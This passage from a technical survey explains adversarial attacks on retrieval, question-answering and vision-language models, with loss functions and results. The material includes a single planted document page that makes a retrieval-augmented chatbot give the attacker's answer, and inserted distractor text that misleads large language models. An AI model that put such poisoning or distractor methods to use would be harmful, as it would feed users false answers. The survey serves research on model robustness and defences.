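$$\sum_{q \in Q} \sum_{x \in X} \max\big(0,\; d(q,c) - d(q,x)\big),$$

where $X$ is the collection. Each picture that is still closer to the query than $c$ adds the amount by which it is ahead. If $c$ is at a distance of 0.9 and three rivals are at 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2, the loss is $0.6 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.9$. To move the picture down, the attacker swaps the two distances. Projected gradient descent then finds the perturbation, either for the picture $c$ or for the query.

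Altering a query that shows a lamp may also cause the search to return shelves and toasters, which would make users suspicious. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a term to the attack's objective that keeps the query's other top results near the top.

The tests of these attacks used MNIST and a network that put a matching digit first for 99.1% of unaltered queries. The table gives the chosen picture's average position in the list as a percentage, from 0% at the top to 100% at the bottom. Each attack involves one picture and one query.

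| Budget ($L_\infty$) | Raise, altering the picture | Lower, altering the picture | Raise, altering the query | Lower, altering the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.1% | 50% | 0.5% |
| 0.03 | 33.4% | 6.3% | 35.6% | 1.9% |
| 0.1 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 14.4% | 5.6% |
| 0.3 | 2.1% | 93.9% | 6.3% | 8.6% |

The budget has to be large before the ranking changes much, and a change of 0.3 is plainly visible on a digit. Even then, an average position of 2.1% is about 210th among the 10,000 test digits, which wouldn't help a seller whose customers look only at the first page. Lowering a picture is easier than raising it. When the attack targeted ten queries at once, raising the picture reached only 17.9%, but lowering it still reached 92.9%. This is probably because a picture can move away from ten queries in many directions, but can be close to all ten only if they are near each other. The weak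 results for lowering a picture by altering the query are at least partly due to the added term, which limits how far the query can move.

### Attacks on hash codes

Search engines that use hash codes pose two problems for an attacker who wants them to return a certain kind of picture, such as cats. The attacker has to choose a target code, and the sign function that produces the codes has a slope of zero almost everywhere, like the rounding defence that Athalye and colleagues broke.

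To make a search return cat pictures, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Attack for Deep Hashing based Retrieval*, aim for the code with the smallest average Hamming distance to the codes of a whole set of cat pictures. They use a set because any one picture may be unusual, with a code closer to those of dogs than to those of other cats. They call the target the anchor code and find it by taking the majority value of each bit. For the three codes 1100, 1010 and 0110, this gives 1110, which differs from each of them by one bit, a total distance of 3. Choosing any of the three codes instead would give a total of 4. The majority vote always finds the best code because each bit contributes to the Hamming distance separately.

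For the gradient, they write bits as +1 and −1 and replace the sign with a smooth function, tanh:

$$\min_{x'}\; -\frac{1}{K}\, h_a^\top \tanh\big(\alpha f(x')\big) \quad\text{such that}\quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $h_a$ is the anchor code and $f(x')$ contains the network's $K$ outputs. The product is largest when every output has the same sign as its bit in the anchor code. The number $\alpha$ starts at 0.1 and rises to 1 during the search. If an output is 5, the slope of the whole function is about 0.08 at the start but would be 0.0002 with $\alpha = 1$. A small $\alpha$ therefore lets the attack change the sign of outputs that are far from zero.

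Bai and colleagues altered 100 queries for each of two picture collections and also attacked two video collections. They measured success by mAP, but counted items with the attacker's target label as the relevant ones. These are the results for 64-bit codes:

| Collection | Unaltered query, target label | Attack aimed at one example | Attack aimed at the anchor code | Unaltered query, its own label |
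|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (pictures) | 2.0% | 65.6% | 82.1% | 70.1% |
| NUS-WIDE (pictures) | 38.7% | 81.3% | 88.8% | 81.6% |
| JHMDB (videos) | 6.9% | 44.4% | 66.1% | 45.5% |
| UCF-101 (videos) | 1.9% | 51.9% | 67.8% | 56.8% |

Altered queries retrieve items from the attacker's target category more reliably than ordinary queries retrieve items from their own. This is probably because the codes of ordinary pictures are scattered around the centre of their category, while the attack pushes a query's code towards the centre of the target category. The attack altered the pictures within a budget of 0.032, and random noise of the same size had almost no effect. On NUS-WIDE, the attack scored 88.8% for the target label, but unaltered queries already scored 38.7%, so the attack's effect is smaller than the 88.8% suggests.

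An untargeted attacker wants the engine to return anything except relevant pictures. The earliest attack of this kind on deep hashing pushed the query's code as far as possible from its original value. But the original code may itself be a poor summary of what the picture shows. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable and Efficient Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Deep Hashing-Based Retrieval*, first compute a better summary, the pharos code, and push the query away from that:

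$$b^\star = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i \sum_j \big(w_i\, b_i^{(p)} - w_j\, b_j^{(n)}\big)\Big).$$

The $b_i^{(p)}$ are the codes of pictures relevant to the query, the $b_j^{(n)}$ are those of irrelevant pictures, and the weights $w$ depend on how many labels a picture shares with the query. Suppose all weights are 1, three relevant pictures have +1, +1 and −1 at some bit, and three irrelevant ones all have +1. A majority vote among the relevant pictures would give +1. But the sum over the nine pairs is $3 - 9 = -6$, so the pharos code has −1 there, the value that distinguishes one of the relevant pictures from the irrelevant ones. The attack therefore pushes the query's bit toward +1, the value all the irrelevant pictures have.

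With 32-bit codes and no defence, this attack lowered mAP from 81.4% to 15.2% on the picture collection FLICKR-25K, from 76.7% to 11.5% on NUS-WIDE, and from 57.9% to 9.4% on MSCOCO. The best earlier attack in the comparison lowered it to 19.6%, 14.3% and 12.4%, so the improvement is modest. The newer attack takes 100 steps by default, while Bai and colleagues used 2,000.

All these attacks on hash codes are white-box, and they may be detectable. Xiao, Wang and Gao (2023), in *Unsupervised Multi-Criteria Adversarial Detection in Deep Image Retrieval*, found that targeted attacks push the network's outputs unusually close to +1 or −1, and built a detector that relies partly on this.

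### Matching pictures with captions

Other engines find pictures for a text, or texts for a picture. An engine that uses CLIP, which has one encoder for pictures and another for texts, ranks items by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and the query's. ALBEF and TCL also have these two encoders, plus layers that process the picture and the text together.

The attacker tries to make a picture and its caption look unrelated to the model. Altering the picture moves only the picture's embedding, in a direction that the attacker worked out on the surrogate's image encoder, and another model may respond differently. Replacing a word in the caption moves the caption's embedding, and the effect should depend less on the surrogate because different models process words in roughly the same way. It is better to choose the two changes jointly, because changes chosen separately may move both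 embeddings in the same direction and leave them close together.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, compared nine attacks, including their own, DeBias-Attack. An attack succeeds if the correct item ranked first before it and ranks lower afterwards. The table gives the attacks' success rates when the task is to find the right caption for a picture, with ALBEF as the surrogate. Flickr30K is a collection of captioned photographs, and the CLIP model in the table is the version with a vision transformer.

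| Attack | What it changes | ALBEF, Flickr30K | TCL, Flickr30K | CLIP, Flickr30K | CLIP, MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | Picture | 92.2% | 24.5% | 11.0% | 21.9% |
| BERT-Attack | Text | 11.9% | 12.2% | 29.6% | 45.2% |
| Co-Attack | Both | 96.7% | 39.9% | 30.0% | 55.6% |
| DeBias-Attack | Both | 100% | 97.7% | 70.1% | 83.9% |

Co-Attack, an early attack that changes the image and text together, did better against TCL than changing either one alone. Against CLIP, it beat the text-only attack by about 10 points on MSCOCO, but on Flickr30K the text-only attack worked about as well.

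DeBias-Attack tries to remove the part of the gradient that merely reflects the surrogate's quirks. To estimate that part, it develops a second perturbation on a picture with almost no content, the average of the whole data set plus a little noise. Adding this perturbation to the real picture gives a reference gradient $g_r$. The attack then subtracts most of the component that the main gradient $g_m$ shares with it:

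$$d = g_m - \beta\, \frac{\max(\langle g_m, g_r\rangle, 0)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r.$$

With $g_m = (3, 4)$, $g_r = (1, 0)$ and $\beta = 0.9$, the fraction is 3 and the corrected direction is $(0.3, 4)$. After each change to the picture, the attack replaces one word of the caption, choosing the word that fits both the original and the altered picture worst. Without the correction ($\beta = 0$), the attack's success rate on CLIP with Flickr30K fell from 70.1% to 56.9%.

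Attacks made on ALBEF succeeded 100% of the time against ALBEF itself, in both search directions and on both collections. Against two CLIP models, they succeeded 70% to 75% of the time on Flickr30K and 82% to 86% on MSCOCO, across both search directions. Attacks made on CLIP and tried on ALBEF succeeded 50% to 67% of the time on Flickr30K. The 97.7% figure for TCL is less certain, because the paper's additional experiments give 91.9% for what appear to be the same settings.

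Some of the successful attacks may not have caused errors, because replacing a word can change what the caption says. If "dog" becomes "horse" in the caption of a dog picture, the search engine should stop ranking that caption first. The success rates for attacks that change the text are therefore upper limits on how often the models were fooled.

### One planted page in a document collection

Many chatbots look up documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Some newer systems store each page as a screenshot to preserve charts and tables. An encoder finds the pages that best match the question, and a vision-language model uses them to write the answer. An outsider may be able to add a page to the collection by publishing it where the system gathers its documents.

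Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025), in *One Pic is All it Takes*, asked whether a single added page could control the answers. The page has to meet two conditions: the encoder must retrieve it for the chosen questions, and the vision-language model must then give the attacker's answer. The loss has a part for each:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_R \mathcal{L}_R + \lambda_G \mathcal{L}_G, \qquad \mathcal{L}_R = \sum_{q \in Q^-} S(q, I') - \sum_{q \in Q^+} S(q, I').$$

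$S(q, I')$ is the similarity between a question and the planted page, $Q^+$ is the set of questions the attacker cares about, and $Q^-$ contains all others. Lowering $\mathcal{L}_R$ makes the page match questions in $Q^+$ and not those in $Q^-$. $\mathcal{L}_G$ is the sum of two terms: the improbability of the attacker's answers to questions in $Q^+$ and the improbability of the correct answers to questions in $Q^-$. The second term keeps the page harmless if it is retrieved for any other question. The attack starts from an ordinary page and changes it within a limit of 8/255.

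The tests used three encoders (CLIP, ColPali and GME) and three small vision-language models (SmolVLM, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL3-2B). CLIP is the oldest encoder and wasn't designed for documents, whereas ColPali and GME were trained to find document pages. The main collection had 1,000 pages. The table shows how often the encoder ranked the planted page first in the white-box attacks, as a range over the three vision-language models.

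| Encoder | One chosen question | Five related questions | Any question |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100% | 80–88% | 90–98% |
| ColPali | 40–60% | 12–20% | 0% |
| GME | 60–80% | 20–24% | 0% |

For a single question, ColPali and GME nearly always ranked the planted page in their top five results. Each single-question figure comes from only five attempts, so 60% means three pages out of five.

CLIP is vulnerable to a page that matches every question because it places texts and pictures in separate regions of the embedding space, so one page can lie closer to all the questions than any ordinary page does. In ColPali and GME the two regions largely overlap, and a page can't be near every question at once. ColPali's similarity measure also helps protect it. When a simple average replaced that measure, an attack that had never succeeded worked 25% of the time.

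To test the second condition, Shereen and colleagues gave the vision-language model only the planted page, as if retrieval had succeeded, and scored how similar its answer was to the attacker's, with 1 for an exact copy. For one question, the average score was at least 0.89 when the attack was also designed to get the page retrieved by CLIP or GME, and 0.55 to 0.80 when it was designed for ColPali. In a separate test with SmolVLM, where the system did its own retrieval, the score was 1.00 with CLIP, 0.56 with GME, and about zero with ColPali.

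When an attacker optimised the page on other models, the encoders never retrieved it, even for a single question. Optimising it on a group of models partly worked, but only if the group included the encoders in use.

Asking a commercial image generator for a suitable page was cruder but worked better. Pages by Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked first 60% to 100% of the time, but the answers scored only 0.40 to 0.55 for similarity. Failed attacks scored about 0.46, because any answer on the same topic is somewhat similar. Pages by GPT-5 steered the answers better but ranked first only 20% to 40% of the time. The successful pages contained readable text, so they resemble ordinary disinformation more than adversarial examples. No black-box attack worked for every question.

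Retrieving five pages instead of one defeated attacks designed for a single page. Adapting the attack to five pages restored some of its success against CLIP, with a score of 0.57 for one question, but not against ColPali or GME. A second model that judged whether the answer was relevant caught many attacks until the attacker included that model in the loss. Other judge models still caught the adapted pages. Rewording the questions made little difference except with ColPali, where the share of pages ranked first fell from 60% to 20%.

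Shereen and colleagues note that a system could also expose a single planted page by comparing the answers it gets from several pages and taking a majority vote, though this would slow the system down and might make its normal answers worse. They tested only open models with up to about 4 billion parameters, and they did not compress the planted pages, although a real system might do so when storing them.

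## Can an added sentence mislead a model that answers questions about a text?

In 2017, sixteen models were tested on questions about paragraphs to which one sentence had been added. The sentence left the correct answer unchanged and misled few people, but it halved the models' average score. Large language models from 2025 still make many more mistakes when added text resembles the question, though unrelated text usually causes fewer mistakes.

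### Answers as spans, and the F1 score

In extractive question answering, a model reads a paragraph and a question, then picks out the stretch of the paragraph, called a span, that answers the question. The best-known test of this skill is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*), for which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid online workers to write 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs.

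An answer can be partly right. The F1 score therefore combines precision $P$, the share of the model's words that are in the correct answer, with recall $R$, the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The score ignores punctuation and articles. Suppose the correct answer is "monsoon trough" and the model picks "movement of the monsoon trough". Without "the", the model's answer has four words, two of them correct, so $P = 0.5$, $R = 1$ and $F_1 = 0.67$. A stricter measure, exact match, gives this answer zero. A model's overall F1 is the average over all questions. By 2017 the best system scored 84.7% and people scored 91.2%.

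### Adding text instead of changing it

A small edit to a text can change the right answer. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, compare "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" with a sentence about Tadakatsu moving there in 1881. Most of the words are the same, but the second sentence is not about Tesla.

Jia and Liang added a sentence to the end of the paragraph and left the existing text and the question unchanged. The closest equivalent to an image attack would be to reword the paragraph without changing its meaning, but they avoided this because no program could do it reliably.

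The main method, AddSent, generates a sentence that looks like an answer to the question. Suppose a paragraph says that Clara Voss designed the old bridge in Leeds, and the question is "Which engineer designed the old bridge in Leeds?"

1. Alter the question. The program replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones: "Which engineer designed the new bridge in Bradford?"
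2. Invent a false answer of the same type as the real one. For a person, this could be "Paul Mercer".
3. Turn both into a statement, using about 50 handwritten rules. The result is often clumsy: "The engineer of Paul Mercer designed the new bridge in Bradford."
4. Have people correct it. Five online workers each edit the sentence, here to "The engineer Paul Mercer designed the new bridge in Bradford." Three others reject any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer.
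5. Append each remaining version to the paragraph in turn, and keep the one that gives the model its worst score.

The correct answer is still Clara Voss, because the new sentence is about a different bridge. But a model that just looks for a name near "engineer", "designed" and "bridge" may pick Paul Mercer.

### How far the scores fell

Jia and Liang developed AddSent and three variants on single and ensemble versions of two models, BiDAF and Match-LSTM. They used 1,000 questions.

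| Variant | What it adds | What the attacker needs | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | Nothing | – | 76% |
| AddSent | The worst of up to five corrected sentences | The model's answers to a few queries | 31% |
| AddOneSent | One corrected sentence, chosen at random | No access to the model | 43% |
| AddAny | Ten words, which may come from the question | The model's probabilities for many queries | 7% |
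| AddCommon | Ten common English words | The same | 46% |

AddAny starts with ten random words and repeatedly replaces one of them with whichever candidate most lowers the model's expected F1, which produces gibberish. It is the most damaging attack in the table, but also the most specific to one model. Word strings made against the single BiDAF system cut its F1 to 4.8%, while the single Match-LSTM system still scored 58.4% on them. AddSent's sentences transferred much better between models.

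Jia and Liang then ran AddSent on twelve more models they had not used while developing it. Across all sixteen, average F1 fell from 75.4% to 36.4%, and no model scored above 47% under the attack. When one of the four original models switched from a right answer to a wrong one, the wrong answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time.

People did the same task as a control. Their F1 was 92.6% on the original paragraphs, 89.2% with AddOneSent and 79.5% with AddSent. The AddSent score is lower partly because it keeps the worst of up to five results, which gives people more chances to make a mistake. Only 27.3% of the errors people made under AddSent came from the added sentence. AddOneSent is the fairer comparison, and it lowered F1 by about 3 points for people and about 32 for the four systems.

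### What retraining repaired

Jia and Liang also retrained BiDAF on paragraphs with added sentences. They made these sentences with only the first three steps, because paying people to correct so many would have cost too much. They tested the retrained model on AddSent and on AddSentMod, which uses different false answers and puts the added sentence at the start of the paragraph.

| Test | F1, ordinary training | F1, training with added sentences |
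|---|---|---|
| Original paragraphs | 75.8% | 75.1% |
| AddSent | 34.8% | 70.4% |
| AddSentMod | 34.3% | 39.2% |

Retraining seemed to solve the problem until the added sentence was moved. The model had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the false answers it had seen in training, so an attacker could still mislead it by putting the added sentence elsewhere or using a different false answer.

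### One phrase for every paragraph

AddSent needs a new sentence for each question. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for a single phrase, called a universal trigger, that would make a model give the attacker's answer to any question of one type, such as "where" questions. The phrase contains the false answer, and the search finds the words to put around it.

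The search is white-box. The loss is the improbability of the false answer's first and last words, averaged over a batch of paragraphs and questions. For each trigger word, with embedding $e$, the search looks for a replacement $e'$ in the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$ that minimises

$$(e' - e)^\top \nabla_e \mathcal{L}.$$

The dot product of the gradient and the change in embedding estimates how much the loss would change if a new word replaced the current one. Suppose the current word has the embedding $(0.2, 0.5)$ and the gradient is $(1, -2)$. Switching to a candidate at $(-0.3, 0.9)$ changes the embedding by $(-0.5, 0.4)$, so the estimate is $-0.5 - 0.8 = -1.3$. Another candidate at $(0.6, 0.4)$ gets $+0.6$, an estimated increase in the loss, which the attacker is trying to lower. The search considers only real words, so it can't end at a point between words. Because the estimate is rough,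 the search runs the model on the most promising candidates and keeps the combinations with the lowest actual loss.

Wallace and colleagues built the triggers using BiDAF, put them at the start of each paragraph, and counted a success only if the model gave exactly the false answer. They also tested the triggers on a version of BiDAF that used ELMo word embeddings instead.

| Question type | False answer | BiDAF, false answer alone | BiDAF, full trigger | ELMo version, full trigger |
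|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | "to kill american people" | 0.6% | 31.6% | 49.7% |
| Who | "donald trump" | 13.8% | 48.3% | 4.2% |
| When | "january 2014" | 28.6% | 44.0% | 31.4% |
| Where | "new york" | 16.9% | 46.7% | 5.9% |

The surrounding words clearly matter, but the attack transfers erratically between models. The 72% success rate for "why" questions in the paper's abstract comes from the ELMo version after Wallace and colleagues had queried it to find which trigger words to remove, so it no longer measures a pure transfer attack.

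The false answer can be replaced with another. With "los angeles" in place of "new york" and the other words unchanged, the "where" trigger worked 49.2% of the time. Cutting every question down to its question word, such as "who?", raised the success rate on BiDAF to 100% for three of the question types and 96% for "why". The model apparently selected text that fit the type of question, and the rest of the question sometimes prevented the error.

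### Do large language models have the same weakness?

The same tests can be used on large language models, which write their answers freely. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that models with up to 405 billion parameters scored substantially lower on Jia and Liang's questions and a second adversarial set than on ordinary SQuAD questions. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) added invented paragraphs to questions that require several steps. GPT-4's F1 fell from 87.1% to 79.9% with two such paragraphs and, on other questions, from 91.1% to 77.0% with four. These losses are much smaller than those in 2017, though the test used only 250 questions.

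Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They used eleven sets of tasks and added either a random document, a random chat history, or a "hard negative", which is misleading text that a language model wrote for that particular question. These are the scores of four of the models on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step reading questions:

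| Model | Nothing added | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0 | 73.7 | 69.4 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 72.3 | 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 69.4 | 64.3 |

A model's score on clean questions appears to be a poor guide to its robustness. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score on the clean questions, and random text barely changed it, but hard negatives lowered it by 50 points, which is more than the average model lost to AddSent. DeepSeek-R1 lost only 13 points to hard negatives.

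The comparison with Jia and Liang's 2017 study is loose, because the added text is longer than one sentence. Lee and colleagues also describe a filter that removed distractors that helped the model, whereas Jia and Liang's workers removed sentences that contradicted the correct answer. If some hard negatives contradict the correct answer, answering from them is a more understandable mistake.

The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, is the relative fall in one small model's harmonic mean, a kind of average that very low scores dominate. One of that model's eleven scores fell from 10.2 to 0.8, while the ordinary average of all eleven fell by about 45%.

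Retraining again gave limited protection. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, with an extra reward for finding the helpful information in the noise. Its average across all tasks improved, but its MuSiQue score with hard negatives rose only from 17.5 to 20.5.

### Sentences about nothing relevant

An added sentence can mislead a model even if it doesn't look like an answer. *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025) describes a 2023 test in which a single irrelevant sentence substantially lowered language models' scores on maths problems. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) searched for sentences that would mislead reasoning models when added to any maths problem.

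Reasoning models are slow and expensive to query, so the attack used a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, as a surrogate. A second language model kept rewriting each problem until the surrogate got it wrong, which worked on 574 of 1,618 problems. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 also appeared to get 114 of the 574 rewritten problems wrong. Human reviewers found that only about 60% of the 114 kept their original meaning, and that R1 was in fact wrong on about 80% of those, leaving roughly 55 successful attacks.

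Rajeev and colleagues took three reusable additions from these: a piece of advice about saving money, a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question suggesting a wrong number as the answer. They tried each on 225 new problems. R1's usual error rate was 1.5%, and at least one of the three additions misled it on 4.5% of the problems, which the paper presents as a threefold increase.

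This is weak evidence. If R1 errs at random 1.5% of the time, it will make at least one error in three tries about 4.4% of the time, even without an attack. The same calculation for the other model, a smaller one trained on R1's outputs, gives about 8.3%, and the paper reports 8.0%. This is only a rough check, because errors on the same problem are unlikely to be fully independent. The results for single additions are more informative. The suggested number doubled R1's error rate, and the advice about saving raised it 1.7 times. The remark about cats left it unchanged, although the abstract says that this remark more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. R1 made so few errors to begin with that doubling them adds only three or four wrong answers among the 225 problems.

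Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, examined the internal computations of five open models, the largest with about 8 billion parameters, to see how an irrelevant sentence affects them. In their running example, the model completes "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Computers are useful." in front lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1. A longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3, nearly as much as the 2.6 drop from a false statement that the capital is Munich.

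The model's information about Germany remained intact, but some attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, shifted part of their attention from the question to the irrelevant sentence. As a result, they contributed less to the right answer. When Kukreja and colleagues blocked about ten heads, or 1% of the total, from attending to the added text, the models regained on average 57% of the accuracy they had lost on four tasks.

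The weakness found in 2017 was still present in 2025 models, and it was severe in some of them when the added text imitated an answer. None of these tests included the leading models of late 2026, so it is uncertain whether those models share the weakness.

### Is this the same weakness as in images?

One could object that AddSent is just a harder reading test. Jia and Liang themselves describe the failure it exposes as the opposite of a classifier's oversensitivity to faint, meaningless noise. A model fooled by the bridge in Bradford is too stable, because it overlooks a change that matters and treats a sentence about another bridge as if it answered the question. AddOneSent needs no search and no access to the model, so its success suggests careless reading, which better models might avoid.

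The objection is right about AddSent, but it doesn't apply to the other results, which are cases of oversensitivity. AddCommon's ten words don't imitate an answer, yet they cut average F1 from 76% to 46% after a search against each model. A person would ignore them, like faint noise in a photograph. The sentence about computers also changes the output despite being irrelevant to the question, though nobody had to search for it.

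Universal triggers fall in between. The attacker finds them with gradients, much as in an image attack, but the experiment with one-word questions indicates that they work largely by exploiting shallow reading. Either weakness lets someone who can add text to a page change the answer, but fixing one may not fix the other. A model that learns to tell the two bridges apart may still answer wrongly when ten meaningless words are added.

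## Can a changed image mislead a model that answers questions about a picture?

An attacker who knows a model's weights can alter a picture to make the model give a chosen wrong answer to a question about it, as long as the answer suits the question. Later attacks lowered models' scores without the attacker knowing what the user would ask, though they were less effective against models built differently from the attacker's own.

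### Attention as a possible protection

In visual question answering (VQA), a model receives a picture and a question, such as "What is the man holding?", and returns a short answer. Models in the 2010s usually chose from a fixed list of about 3,000 common answers, so the task resembled image classification with the question as an extra input.

Many of these models used attention. The model gives each region $r$ of the picture a weight $a_r$, which depends on the picture and the question, and then works with the weighted average of the regions' features $v_r$:

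$$v = \sum_r a_r v_r, \qquad \sum_r a_r = 1.$$

Suppose the question is about a traffic sign, and the model gives an attention weight of 0.90 to the stop sign and 0.05 each to the sky and a street sign. A change to the sky's features then has only a twentieth of its full effect. Attention might therefore protect a model by reducing the effect of most of the perturbation.

But the model computes the weights from the same picture, and the attacker can trace a gradient through that computation too. An attack can therefore move the weight from the stop sign to the street sign and also change the features of either sign.

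*Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested whether changed images could mislead two question-answering models that use attention. MCB, which won a visual question answering (VQA) competition in 2016, uses the same network for every question. N2NMN assembles a network from modules to suit each question, which might make it harder to attack.

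### The attack on MCB and N2NMN

For a picture $x$, a question $Q$ and a target answer $y^t$, the attack looks for an altered picture $x'$ that minimises

$$L(x', Q, y^t) + \lambda_1\, \mathbf{1}[y^p \neq y^t]\,\big(\tau - L(x', Q, y^p)\big) + \lambda_2 \max\big(0,\; d(x',x) - B + \epsilon\big).$$

$L$ measures how improbable an answer is, using the negative logarithm of its probability, and $y^p$ is the model's current answer. The first term makes the target more probable. The second term makes the current answer less probable and is zero once the model gives the target. The constant $\tau$ only keeps the second term from going below zero.

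With $\lambda_1 = 1$, the first two terms add up to $\tau$ plus Carlini and Wagner's logit margin, because the softmax denominator cancels. Once the target is the top answer, the first term keeps raising the target's probability.

The third term penalizes only changes above $B - \epsilon = 18$, where $d$ is the typical change to a colour value on a scale of 0 to 255, whereas Carlini and Wagner's attack penalizes any increase in the perturbation. The average change stayed below 10, or 4% of the brightness range. Show-and-Fool needed smaller changes, but it was designed to keep them small, so the difference doesn't show that VQA models are harder to fool.

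Xu and colleagues built several test sets. VQA-A combines many questions with few pictures, and VQA-B does the reverse. An attack succeeds only if the model gives exactly the target answer.

| Test set | Pictures | Target questions and answers | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 100 | 100, with plausible wrong answers chosen by hand | 100% on both models |
| VQA-A | 5 | 6,000 | 94.3% to 96.2%, depending on the picture and model |
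| VQA-B | 5,000 | 10 | Nine pairs: from every picture. One pair: from none |
| Meaningless answers | 5 | 100 | MCB 7.8%, N2NMN 4.6% |

Attention did not prevent the attack. In Xu and colleagues' examples, both models' attention shifted with the answer, from the stop sign in the original picture to a street sign in the altered one. N2NMN's modules gave little protection either. N2NMN gave the target answers with lower confidence than MCB, but the attack's success rates on VQA-A were about the same for both models.

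A model can locate an object correctly and still describe it wrongly. The same study attacked DenseCap, a model that draws boxes around parts of a picture and captions each one. The attack changed the captions but not the boxes. In one altered picture, DenseCap still found the plates but captioned all of them "a window on a building".

### What the unreachable answers imply

On VQA-A, the choice of picture changed the attack's success rate by less than two percentage points. Success depended far more on the target question and answer. For each model, the attack failed on all 5,000 pictures for exactly one question-answer pair in VQA-B. For N2NMN it was "Who manufactured this plane?" with the answer "japan", and for MCB it was a question about a girl holding an object in each hand, with the answer "playing wii". Both pairs are in the half of VQA-B that uses rare questions and answers.

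Xu and colleagues attribute this to a language prior, a model's tendency to favour certain answers because of the question alone. A model that has learned to answer "What colour" questions with a colour gives "seven" a tiny probability whatever the picture shows. The attacker can change the picture but not the question, so some answers may be impossible to produce.

The test with meaningless answers supports this explanation. When the target for "What animal is next to the man?" was "partly", the attack confused MCB without making it answer "partly". Its top answer was "yes", with a probability of 4.2%. In another test, Xu and colleagues asked both models "What sport is this?" about 5,000 pictures. Using a single unrelated picture, the attack could make each model give any answer it had given at least once in that test.

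A classifier has no such restriction, and Carlini and Wagner reached every target label they tried. But the restriction hardly protects a VQA model's users, because plausible wrong answers are the most likely to deceive them, and attacks aiming for such answers always succeeded on the Gold set. A strong language prior is also a fault in itself, since a model that ignored the picture completely would withstand every image attack but be useless. N2NMN gave fewer distinct answers than MCB and relied less on the picture.

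The attacks' failure doesn't prove that no suitable picture exists. The exact-match rule counts some near misses as failures, such as "left" when the target was "to left".

### Attacking through a related model

Xu and colleagues knew both models' weights. They also tested the 100 Gold pictures made for each model on the other one. Of those made for MCB, 79 produced the target answer on N2NMN, and 60 of those made for N2NMN did so on MCB. These rates are high for targeted attacks, probably because both models use features from the same image network, ResNet-152.

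Later VQA models began as general models, pre-trained on pictures with captions, which developers then fine-tuned to answer questions. The pre-trained versions are often public. Yin, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *VQAttack*, used one such model as a surrogate to attack VQA models they treated as unknown. Their attack is untargeted and changes both the picture and the question:

1. Alter the picture so that the surrogate's internal features differ as much as possible from those of the original.
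2. Have a language model turn the question and its correct answer into a statement, then blank out the answer. "What room is this?" with the answer "kitchen" might become "This room is a ___". Alter the picture further so that the surrogate is less likely to fill in "kitchen". This step is needed because the surrogate has learned to fill in missing words but not to answer questions.
3. At intervals, alter the picture and the question together. The attack replaces words with substitutes that shift the features in the desired direction, and keeps a replacement only if an automatic measure finds the new question similar enough to the old one.

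Yin and colleagues used 6,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard collection, and 1,000 from TextVQA, where the model often has to read text in the picture. All five models in the study had answered these questions correctly. The success rates in the table are averages of the paper's individual results. In the middle columns, the surrogate and the target are different models. In the last column, the target is a fine-tuned version of the surrogate.

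| Attack | What it changes | VQAv2, different model | TextVQA, different model | VQAv2, fine-tuned surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | Question | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| SSP | Picture | 20% | 13% | 50% |
| Co-Attack | Both | 16% | 14% | 42% |
| VQAttack | Both | 34% | 23% | 73% |

Changing both the image and the question is not enough to make an attack better, since SSP, the strongest image-only attack, beats Co-Attack, which changes both, on VQAv2. VQAttack does better than either, but it still failed in about two thirds of attempts on a different model. Its success rate ranged from 13% to 61% on VQAv2. Fine-tuning a public model is much riskier for the developer, because the attacker's surrogate then shares most of the target's structure.

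The averages are slightly uncertain because one row is probably a copying error. Six of the seven VQAv2 figures are identical for two different surrogates attacking the same target. The attack also shares a weakness with the caption-changing attacks on image search, since a new word may change the question's meaning and the automatic measure may miss this.

### One picture for questions the attacker hasn't seen

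Someone who publishes an altered picture usually can't control or predict what people will ask about it. If the picture was altered to make a model answer one question wrongly, the model may still answer others correctly. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *QAVA*, therefore looked for a perturbation that would spoil the answers to unknown questions.

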